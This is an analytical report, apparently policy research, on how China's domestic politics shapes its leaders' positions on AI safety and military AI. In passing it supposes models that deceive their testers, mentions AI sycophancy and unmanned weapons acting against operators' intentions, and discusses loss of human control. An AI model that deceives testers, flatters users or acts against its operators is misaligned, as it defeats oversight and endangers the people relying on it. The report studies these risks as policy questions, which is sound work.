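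The next issue of *Qiushi* carried an article by Xi. In its passage on AI, he named addiction, deepfakes and data leaks, according to HK01's *習近平《求是》刊文* ("Xi Jinping writes in *Qiushi*"). The article carries more authority than anything by Qing Yuan, but it was a speech about the internet that Xi had given to the Politburo on 28 November 2025, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about superintelligence a year later.

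Qing Yuan's warning could also be a signal to Washington, because it appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But *Qiushi* comes out twice a month on fixed dates, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would show that the editors chose the article for that issue because of the meeting. The other two interpretations are compatible with each other. The best test of whether the warning has become policy is whether a Central Committee text or a new speech by Xi repeats it.

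### Catalogues of quotations

MIRI's *Promising Signals*, a July 2026 memo, collects statements that show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. Zeng Yi appears in four of its 12 entries. Nearly all the statements come from international events, diplomatic documents or publications with foreign readers, including speeches at Davos and the United Nations. This is reasonable for MIRI's purpose, since an offer to cooperate has to reach foreigners, but it makes the memo weak evidence against the view that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant for foreign audiences.

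The choice of quotation also affects how a speaker's views appear. MIRI quotes Xi's July remarks on keeping AI under human control but leaves out his line about a horse that should run fast. Someone collecting evidence of Chinese enthusiasm could quote the line about the horse and omit the remarks on control. Huang Tiejun could be cited as evidence of either concern or enthusiasm. Logogram quotes his fears, but it also records his hope in 2015 that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, and his later description of AGI as a "guardian" of human civilization.

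Wasil and Durgin's 2024 paper, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, separates officials from scholars, which makes it more informative than an unsorted list. Its comparison between the two countries is harder to interpret. An American scientist who attacks government policy risks much less than a Chinese one, so equal numbers of warnings would not show that equal numbers of people are worried.

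If Mahnken suspected that nobody in China discusses these risks, a catalogue with a few authentic quotations is enough to disprove that. But it cannot show how common the concern is, because the compiler does not report how many people said the opposite or said nothing. A better catalogue would start with a fixed list of people, such as every member of a ministry's expert committee. The compiler would record each person's statements expressing or dismissing concern, with the date, language and audience, and note who had made none. Even this catalogue would not show whether anyone in power paid attention to the statements.

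### What would be better evidence

Budgets and rules are better evidence than speeches because they commit money or restrict something the government wants. A useful budget would list spending on preventing loss of control over AI separately from spending on censorship and cybersecurity. A single total for AI *anquan* would not be enough, since the word covers all three.

Binding rules should be read with similar care. In his People's Daily commentary, Meng Fanzhe cites a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents as an example of progress. But the verb he uses, *xiada* (下达), may mean only that the authorities have commissioned the standard. Once the standard exists, analysts can check whether it limits what agents may do without human permission or mostly concerns content and data.

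The delays to chatbots in 2023 show that the state will hold back products while it settles its rules on content. It would be even stronger evidence if the state blocked a commercially valuable model because the model had deceived its testers, since that would show that officials were willing to forgo commercial benefits to guard against loss of control. But outsiders might never hear about such a refusal, because the company would have little reason to announce it and the regulator could settle the matter privately. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

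Surveys could measure expert opinion directly if researchers first defined whom they were studying. They might invite everyone who has helped draft China's AI safety standards, promise anonymity, and ask separately how likely loss of control is, how soon it might happen and what the government should do. A low response rate would leave the results very uncertain. If 100 of 300 experts answered and 40 were worried, the share of all 300 who were worried could be anywhere from 13% to 80%, depending on the views of the 200 who did not reply. If another 100 answered in the same proportions, the range would narrow to 27% to 60%.

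## How domestic politics shapes the leadership's position on AI safety

Between 2023 and 2026, Xi Jinping went from asking for human control over AI to warning in public that people might lose that control. In the same years, his government pushed AI into more of the economy and did not pass a general AI law. Analysts explain this combination in several ways, all based on China's domestic politics.

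### What the leaders have said and done

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles from October 2023, Xi endorsed the principle that AI must always remain under human control. Sheehan notes that the words echoed the science ministry committee's 2021 ethical norms.

Three signals from the summer of 2024 are harder to interpret. Xi's letter to Andrew Yao and the study guide for officials are ambiguous, as earlier sections explained. The Third Plenum decision in July carries more weight because it instructed the state to build a system for supervising AI *anquan*. A later op-ed in People's Daily went further than the official explainer and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large models controllable. The government did not set up a safety institute in the months that followed.

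In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented" risks. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* collects experts' conflicting interpretations of his remarks. Scott Singer called them Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed, since the official summary did not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position, noting that such summaries usually give safety a sentence or two, while this one gave it a paragraph and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But they doubted that the new emphasis would speed up standards bodies that already had detailed work plans.

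Xi spoke more clearly about loss of control in 2026. He raised it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In July, he told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the July speech was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She does not think it shows that the leaders worry about AI systems with goals of their own, though Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may hint that they do.

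Xi's speech also repeated the call he had made fifteen months earlier for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He may have repeated it because the leadership is committed to these measures, or because officials have made little progress on them. Xi's first point was about innovation and open-source AI, and he also criticized countries that stretch the concept of national security.

Two American visitors to the conference came away with different impressions, both published by Graylin and colleagues. Paul Triolo thought Xi's remarks were groundbreaking, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in Beijing. Both visitors could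 be right, because Triolo was describing the safety research community, while Graylin was describing the people who enforce the rules.

Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a government dialogue on AI. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

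The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The dialogue's name is poor evidence that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence because, by the White House's account, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

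Neither arrangement limits what a Chinese company may build. Beijing's choice of delegates could show how seriously it takes the dialogue. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

### Control when strong, growth when weak

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which China's leaders relax the rules when they think the country is behind in technology and reassert political control when they feel strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four phases.

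| Phase | China's position | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up in AI; steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Published a national AI plan, invested heavily and regulated little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Ahead in facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Stopped Ant Group's share sale, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
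| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened its rules on generative AI and delayed a general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's success, but with a weak economy | Promoted AI across the economy, required labels on AI-generated content and tightened oversight of DeepSeek |

The best evidence for the theory is the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023. The April draft required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which is effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. By contrast, in 2021, when the economy was growing fast, the government devastated the private tutoring industry with little hesitation.

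However, four phases offer only a limited test of the theory, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. Growth was also healthy in the first phase, but regulation was light, so a strong economy alone does not lead to control. The labelling rules are also doubtful evidence of renewed confidence. Singer and Sheehan count them as part of the tightening after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* traces the requirement to a 2021 regulation, which officials kept refining through the supposedly relaxed years. They adopted the final rules two months after the breakthrough, too soon for it to have been the main cause.

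The theory does not make a clear prediction for 2026, because confidence in Chinese technology should lead to more control and a weak economy should lead to less. Singer and Sheehan acknowledged that technological confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, and that this would make policy harder to anticipate.

Some signs suggest that the government is tightening control over AI. Regulators have written strict rules for companion chatbots and are developing safeguards for AI agents. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering restricting exports of advanced Chinese models. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to DigiChina, expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. But Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, and heads of Chinese laboratories told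 Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models' weights.

Even if regulation does tighten, the reason may be fear of the models rather than confidence. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese officials saw the safety of large models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and take it more seriously now that they are close to the frontier. More capable models make leaders more confident, but they are also more dangerous. The kind of rule could help show which explanation is right. Confident leaders would probably tighten control of companies and content in general. Leaders acting out of fear would first require tests of whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, or resist human control. Limits on exporting models would not settle the question, because their purpose might be to stop foreigners from acquiring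 Chinese technology.

### Rivalry between ministries

In August 2024 The Economist reported that a national AI law planned for that year had been dropped from the government's agenda because ministries disagreed over safety and speed. If such rivalry explains policy, measures that need many agencies' consent should stall, while narrower rules led by one agency should keep appearing. This is roughly what has happened. The internet regulator (CAC) has led successive sets of rules, but the national law has not been passed.

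The status of China's proposed AI law is still vague. Delegates to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, have repeatedly proposed such a law, but the 2025 reports of the committees that review delegates' proposals contained no meaningful update, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. Cao and Jiang (2026) report in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* that in March 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee, which passes most laws, promised only "further research".

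The State Council sounded more urgent in May, when its annual plan promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. But *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a translation in National Law Review, lists no AI law among the 14 draft laws the council intended to submit that year. A vice minister of justice repeated the promise two weeks later, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). "Comprehensive legislation" need not mean a single law, since the same passage of the plan mentions separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains.

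On 6 November the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and activities in Antarctica, among others, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law. The committee also ratified the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ministries can more easily agree on an organization that trains foreigners and promotes Chinese technology than on a law deciding which ministry may block a Chinese product.

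Chinese agencies compete with one another. Officials judge an agency's influence partly by the order in which agencies sign a regulation, and this affects budgets and careers. The state economic planner (NDRC) signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The NDRC became the leadership's coordinator on AI around that time, though Sheehan is unsure whether it does this work itself or leads a committee of several agencies.

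A coordinator with the leaders' backing has had about three years to settle the ministries' disagreements, which is also a reason to doubt that rivalry alone held up the law. Singer and Sheehan instead attribute the delay to the leadership's decision to put growth first after ChatGPT. The two explanations overlap, since ministries that favored growth may have won the argument. A record of the drafting would help distinguish them. It would point to rivalry if it showed disputes over which agency should enforce the law, and to concern about growth if it showed that the leaders chose not to use a finished draft.

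Agencies' positions also change. The CAC used to have a reputation for punishing companies, but it has reportedly become more helpful to them. The NDRC is said to be increasingly worried about jobs. Sheehan heard what he calls a rumor that He Lifeng, the vice premier who used to lead the NDRC, commissioned a study of AI's effect on employment.

### Growth, jobs and local officials

Another explanation is that leaders want AI to support a weak economy and will restrict it mainly where it threatens jobs or stability. Local incentives favor rapid adoption. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Local governments therefore offer AI companies office space, some computing power and meetings with city and provincial leaders. Liaoning, a province in the industrial northeast, wants an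 AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

None of these four measures rewards an official for making a dangerous model safer. An accident that caused unrest would count against the official in charge of the affected area, but the company may have trained the model in another province.

Concern about jobs has grown quickly among people who advise the government. Sheehan asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks, first in early 2024 and again in early 2026. Jobs rose from sixth to second, almost level with misinformation. He describes the exercise as very unscientific, but the change matches what he sees in official documents.

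Several of these advisers separately told Sheehan that events in Wuhan were a turning point. In June 2024, as Baidu was expanding its driverless taxis there, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A robotaxi then hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by ordering robotaxis and canceling at the last minute, but he could find no record of this. He thinks the story is plausible because collective action tends to get the Party's attention, and because the publicly known events seem too small to have been a turning point.

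The "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption but also called for assessments of AI's risks to employment. A national standard now explains how to carry out these assessments, although they are not compulsory. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company could not dismiss someone just because AI could do the job, since the company had chosen to adopt AI. Sheehan suspects that the authorities want to slow layoffs and gain time. Xi has warned against "welfarism", or overly generous benefits, so large payments to displaced workers are less likely.

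These measures affect how employers use AI but don't restrict the development of more powerful models. A government could make it very hard to replace a taxi driver and still encourage DeepSeek to build AGI. The incentives also can't fully explain the concern about jobs, because local officials already wanted growth and stability in early 2024, when Sheehan's respondents put jobs near the bottom of the list. Sheehan argues that today's leaders had watched income per person grow 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and assumed that AI, like earlier upheavals, would leave most people better off. They became worried once the post-pandemic recovery disappointed workers.

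Xi's talk of loss of control could have an economic motive. Lu points out that Chinese leaders have more reason to address foreign concerns about safety as they try to win users abroad. A government that cared only about growth might therefore still make speeches about safety.

### No organized opposition

In the United States, unions, parents, environmental groups and courts can all put pressure on AI companies. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, argues that China has no independent equivalent, because since 2012 the government has crushed independent organizations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labor activists. People in China can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but they have few ways to organize a campaign. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that a proposed national online ID would expand state control, the authorities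 deleted her posts and suspended her account.

If Wang is right, the leadership should face little pressure to restrain AI, and the pressure it does face should come from people with access to officials. The revision of the 2023 rules supports this. Scholars and companies got officials to loosen the draft, but no union or consumer group could campaign to keep it strict. The scientists who worry about losing control of AI also have access, so they can argue for caution, but they depend on officials being willing to listen.

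Chan describes policymakers as fearing unrest, and this fear partly takes the place of organized opposition. Censors watch for whatever makes people angry, so officials may learn about a grievance before anyone has organized around it. Wang agrees that the state can act quickly against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, but stresses that the state sets the terms.

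Fear of unrest gives the leadership the most reason to regulate harms that ordinary people notice. Drivers know when they lose fares, and parents may notice a child's attachment to a chatbot, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory would know that a model had deceived its testers. One would therefore expect strict rules on chatbots and layoffs and much weaker ones on frontier risks, and China's current rules broadly fit that pattern. A serious accident inside China caused by an AI system that escaped human control could change this quickly.

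The lack of campaigns helps explain why leaders have not felt forced to slow AI down, but weak opposition can also make restraint easier, because companies can do little to resist once the leaders decide to act. The government stopped executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and then blocked the deal on national security grounds. A leadership convinced that a model was too dangerous could presumably stop its release in the same way.

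Wang also expects Beijing to be more unified than Washington in negotiations. Given the rivalry between ministries, that is possible only if they settle their disputes before the talks or the leadership overrules them. The long wait for an AI law suggests that on some questions neither has happened.

### The climate parallel

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) compares Beijing's attitude to AI risk with its earlier attitude to climate change. China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for years. Its leaders argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. Some Chinese commentators went further and alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Chinese officials and newspapers now make similar arguments about calls to slow AI down.

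Chan dates the change on climate to the second half of the 2000s. In 2006, after four years of study, twelve government agencies reported that climate change already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. The Five-Year Plan that began in 2011 made clean technology a central goal, and public denial of climate change largely stopped, possibly with help from censors. On this account, Chinese leaders will take large-scale AI risks more seriously when they see those risks as a threat to China, and foreign demands will achieve little by themselves. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) similarly expects each country to act on AI safety for its own reasons. He warns against trading chips for Chinese promises, because a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety work.

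The Chinese response to American slowdown proposals in 2026 gives this argument some support. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements but that the government did not respond officially. The government objected only in September, after an essay by Dario Amodei combined the proposal with tighter export controls and criticism of the Communist Party. Most of the objections were about how Amodei described China. His essay was also more detailed than the earlier statements, so its treatment of China may not be the only reason it got a response.

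Zhuang found that many people in Chinese technology and policy outside official circles doubted Amodei's motives or the feasibility of a slowdown, but did not reject the idea outright. In private conversations, some influential policy advisers expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing development as one possible response. Their names are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to the leadership. The warning in *Qiushi* about human survival is another sign that the concern no longer comes only from abroad.

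The biggest weakness in the parallel with climate policy is that acting on climate change also benefited China in other ways. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so clean energy made it more secure, and it now exports solar panels and electric cars. Chan replies that energy security can't explain everything, because China has plenty of coal and is still trying to move away from it. Some AI safety work could bring similar benefits. Companies might sell more models if customers trusted them, and better defenses against hacking would protect Chinese power grids. But a pause in training the most powerful models would not create an export industry, and leaders who fear falling behind would see it mainly as a setback.

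The 2006 report could also cite droughts already happening in China, whereas the worst AI dangers have not happened anywhere. A comparable Chinese study of AI would have to estimate the damage a runaway system could do to the country's banks, hospitals and power supply. The official safety framework lists such dangers, but an estimate of the damage would give the leadership more reason to act than a list does.

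Even a convincing study might not lead China to accept foreign limits. In 2007, a year after the climate report, President Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that economic development was the top priority for developing ones. Clean technology became central to national planning in 2011, five years after the report. If AI followed the same schedule, a study published in 2027 would change national planning in about 2032, long after many American developers expect AI to be improving itself.

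## How domestic politics shapes the leadership's position on military AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes to use AI in nearly every part of warfare, while its newspaper repeatedly says that a human commander must make the final decision. China's leaders have also publicly endorsed human control, but so briefly that they have ruled out very little. Outsiders partly attribute this position to domestic politics, especially the Party's need to command the army, Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers, and Taiwan.

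### Official positions

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown's CSET, Bresnick (2024) explains that Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization came first, followed by informatization, the use of information technology for command and precision strikes. The current goal is intelligentization (智能化), broadly the use of AI and other advanced technologies for military purposes. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, but the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks Chinese definitions are deliberately vague.

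Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo session on 30 July 2026. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system". He also told the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, its centenary year.

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China has since 2018 supported a ban on only a narrow class of these weapons. Its 2018 and 2022 papers list five features of this class: the weapons are lethal, act without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things that people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off would be allowed. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so China would give up almost nothing that a competent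 army would want.

China's diplomats sound more cautious when they speak in general terms. In September 2026 Sun Lei, a deputy head of China's UN mission, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to NDTV.

The leadership's clearest commitment on military AI is that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement did not cover conventional weapons, or AI that advises the people making a nuclear decision.

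### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

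The broader promise would apply to a drone's choice of target, while a general could keep the narrower one by approving an offensive and leaving every later decision to machines.

China's account is shorter and does not mention the military. According to Xinhua's Chinese record, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to the same record, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence". Xinhua's record of the September talks at the White House has a similar sentence about human control and does not mention weapons in connection with AI either. Xi had used almost the same words in his July speech in Shanghai, so the sentence from Shenzhen is not evidence that he agreed to anything new.

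No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump's description was vaguer. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: discussed AI with President Xi, both agree some limits are a good thing") (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favored at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

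Perhaps Xi made a general remark about human control and Bessent gave it a military meaning, or perhaps Xi agreed to something specific and preferred not to publish it. The Lima statement makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, because it shows that Beijing will put a military commitment in writing when it wants to. The two governments could settle the question by using their new dialogue on AI to write a joint text that names the decisions reserved for people.

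How human involvement is defined matters because a person can be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He also said the PLA wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, which would leave its officers less time to question a recommendation.

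### What Chinese military writers say about risk

Earlier research, including Ryan Fedasiuk's 2020 report for CSET, covered how Chinese experts expect AI to change warfare and deterrence. Bresnick studied the obstacles they think China faces. He searched a Chinese academic database for papers published from 2020 to 2022, read 130 on military AI, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, defense industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the rest listed no affiliation.

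The writers expected AI to help China catch up with the American military or overtake it, but many did not trust the technology. They worried that officers could not understand why a system made a recommendation, that enemies could corrupt its training data, and that people might lose control of it. Some warned against using poorly understood algorithms in nuclear command or early-warning systems. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought emerging technologies could make preemptive strikes more likely and escalation harder to control.

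Other worries were more specific to China. The country has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper.

These papers are good evidence that Chinese defense experts can discuss such risks in journals, most of which belong to the PLA, the defense industry or other parts of the state. They are weaker evidence of how common the worry is. Bresnick chose the 59 papers because they discussed obstacles, and his search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence", which probably favored authors who think about how wars start. He does not claim that the writers influence the PLA.

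*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) used a less selective sample, consisting of all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, found that 132 of them discussed intelligentization. The uses they covered included decision-making (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), influencing people's thinking (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

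Many of the articles warned of dangers, including unmanned weapons that act against their operators' intentions and operations that move too fast for political leaders to follow. But the writers disagreed about whether humans would stay in command. Some said humans would control the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Others expected AI to move in stages from helping officers to dominating battlefield decisions, and thought it might eventually surpass most commanders.

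Takagi concludes that the PLA pursues military AI despite knowing the risks because its writers expect AI to create new forms of war, in which many of today's problems may no longer matter. They also believe that a first-class army designs the next kind of war while others react to it, which gives them a reason to build new systems quickly even if they accept the warnings about current ones.

The largest study, which also covers the longest period, is Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for particular words and phrases. The number stating that a human commander keeps final authority or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. As a share of articles mentioning AI, those affirming human authority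 grew only from about 4.7% to 6.1%, so most of the increase came from PLA Daily writing more about AI.

In a typical article on 31 December 2024, PLA Daily said that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its articles show what the institution has authorized, as Lim says, and not what individual officers believe.

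Lee, in the SCSP report that divides Chinese agencies between control and speed, judged that public PLA doctrine shows little support for restraint. That is right if restraint means giving up a capability. The writers Bresnick studied favored developing AI weapons despite the risks, and mostly wanted better data, standards and testing so that China could field weapons that work. Lee's judgment is less accurate if restraint includes keeping people in charge of decisions, which the PLA's own newspaper has demanded for years. Public doctrine is also limited evidence of what officers favor, because the PLA has published so little of it on intelligentized warfare that one would not expect to find restraint there even if they supported it.

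### The Party's command of the army

Party leaders have long worried about losing control of the PLA. At the July Politburo session, Xi said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command" (Gokce, 2026, *China's Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces*). A machine that decides for itself when to fire might seem to violate that rule. If the leaders think so, they have a domestic reason to keep humans in command, whatever Washington proposes.

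Xi's remarks are documented, but their connection to AI is an inference. He demanded obedience and called for more intelligent weapons in the same session, with no sign that he saw a conflict. PLA Daily rarely makes the connection either. In the articles Lim studied, operational arguments for human command outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. The most common argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim cautions that officers may use professional language for political purposes, including protecting their own standing.

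The Party's need for control could also make AI attractive. Xi told officers in 2026 that the military must have nobody with a "divided heart" toward the Party, according to Deccan Herald's *China Military Crisis*. Software has no patrons or political ambitions, so a leader who feared disloyal generals might prefer it. But some of Bresnick's writers worried that an adversary could take over a military computer system.

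AI's effect on central control probably depends on where the PLA uses it. A system at headquarters that tracks every unit gives the center more control, while a drone that picks targets after losing radio contact gives it less. On this reasoning, Xi would welcome AI that informs commanders and be warier of AI that acts far from them. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit how well it can use AI advice, which could cause difficulties even at headquarters.

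The PLA's rules for drones that lose contact would be a good test of the leadership's priorities. If leaders most feared machines acting alone, they would order the drones to break off an attack and return. If they cared more about speed, or trusted their programmers more than their officers, they might let the drones finish it. Outsiders are unlikely to see such rules in peacetime, though exercises might offer clues.

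### The purges and expert caution

Xi has removed so many officers that the purges could affect almost any military policy. At least 30 generals and admirals ran commands and specialized departments at the start of 2023, according to *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026), a New York Times analysis reprinted by Business Standard. By February 2026, only seven generals seemed to be in active roles. A Center for Strategic and International Studies database lists 101 senior officers removed since 2022, according to The Tribune's *Xi attempts to restore order in the PLA* (2026).

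In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The Politburo had expelled both from the Party by late September (The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026)). Without them, the Central Military Commission had two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career investigating other officers.

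The remaining officers may be afraid to warn Xi about weapons he wants. Joel Wuthnow, whose argument Lim summarizes, expects the greater danger to come in the late 2020s, when new commanders will have better credentials but less standing to challenge Xi's optimism about war. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu had told Xi that he was modernizing the military too quickly, but the reasons for their removal are uncertain.

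Technical warnings still appear in print despite the purges. PLA Daily published 77 articles connecting AI with the quality or management of data in 2025, and 71 more in the first half of 2026. In June 2026 it warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

Officers can flatter their superiors too. Lim looked in the newspaper for any article saying that officers frightened by the purges might file false reports, and that these reports could then mislead military AI, but found none. Yet disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about the false reports.

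The most likely reason for the gap is that nobody can publish an article blaming Xi's campaign for bad data. But Lim accepts that open sources can't show whether officers have missed the problem or see it and keep quiet. His keyword search could also miss indirect criticism, such as an essay about a foreign army that lied to its leader. Internal test reports would be better evidence. If they showed that evaluators still rejected AI systems that senior leaders favored, the purges would not have stopped the most useful kind of caution.

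### Distrust of generals and trust in machines

The purges might also make Xi rely more on AI. In CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argue that the leadership does not fully trust the military's chain of command. They say it may therefore hope that AI decision-support systems can compensate for an officer corps they call "weak and inexperienced". FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) makes the related argument that China uses AI war games and planning tools as a substitute for combat experience.

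The one documented case of AI standing in for commanders took place in a laboratory. CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* reports that Chinese researchers built an "AI commander" for large war games because senior officers were too few and too busy to take part in many of them. Humans kept command authority at real headquarters. The project shows that a shortage of commanders can lead the PLA to use AI, but the reason given was the officers' availability, not their loyalty.

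The PLA's procurement requests show real demand for AI but are weaker evidence of motive. CSET's related report examined thousands of these requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They overlap with earlier purges but predate Zhang's fall in 2026, so they cannot show a response to it. Xi was calling for intelligentization in 2017, long before the current purges, so distrust of today's generals could have accelerated the policy but did not start it.

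If Xi does want machines to make up for unreliable officers, the purges may make those machines worse. A planning system that uses readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records will repeat any lies officers put in them. Lim points out that systems trained mostly on sensor data, such as those that track submarines, have much less of this problem. AI would therefore be least dependable for judging whether the army is ready to fight, which is where a leader who distrusts his generals would most want help.

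Newer procurement records could test whether AI is replacing distrusted or missing commanders. According to Lim, full generals lead only the Eastern and Central theater commands, while lower-ranking officers lead the other three. If AI is filling the gap, those three should have ordered more decision-making systems since the purges than the Eastern and Central commands have, after allowing for their different missions. If all five order similar systems, competition with the United States is probably a better explanation.

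### Taiwan and the cost of restraint

Taiwan gives the leadership a reason to avoid limits on military AI. The PLA has prepared plans for conflict there and in the South China Sea, and the AI commander project was meant to help test such plans. Most experts in Bresnick's study believed the United States was ahead in military AI. A Chinese leader who expected to face American forces could therefore think that promising to wait for human approval would give the stronger side an advantage in speed.

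The plans and the experts' fears are documented, but their effect on Xi's position is inferred. The claim about nationalism has even less support. None of these studies measured whether public opinion limits what Xi can accept on military AI, and the Party has much control over how the public hears about any agreement. For example, Xi could describe human control as a Chinese principle that America had accepted. A leaked instruction telling editors to play down the Shenzhen agreement for fear of a nationalist reaction would support the claim.

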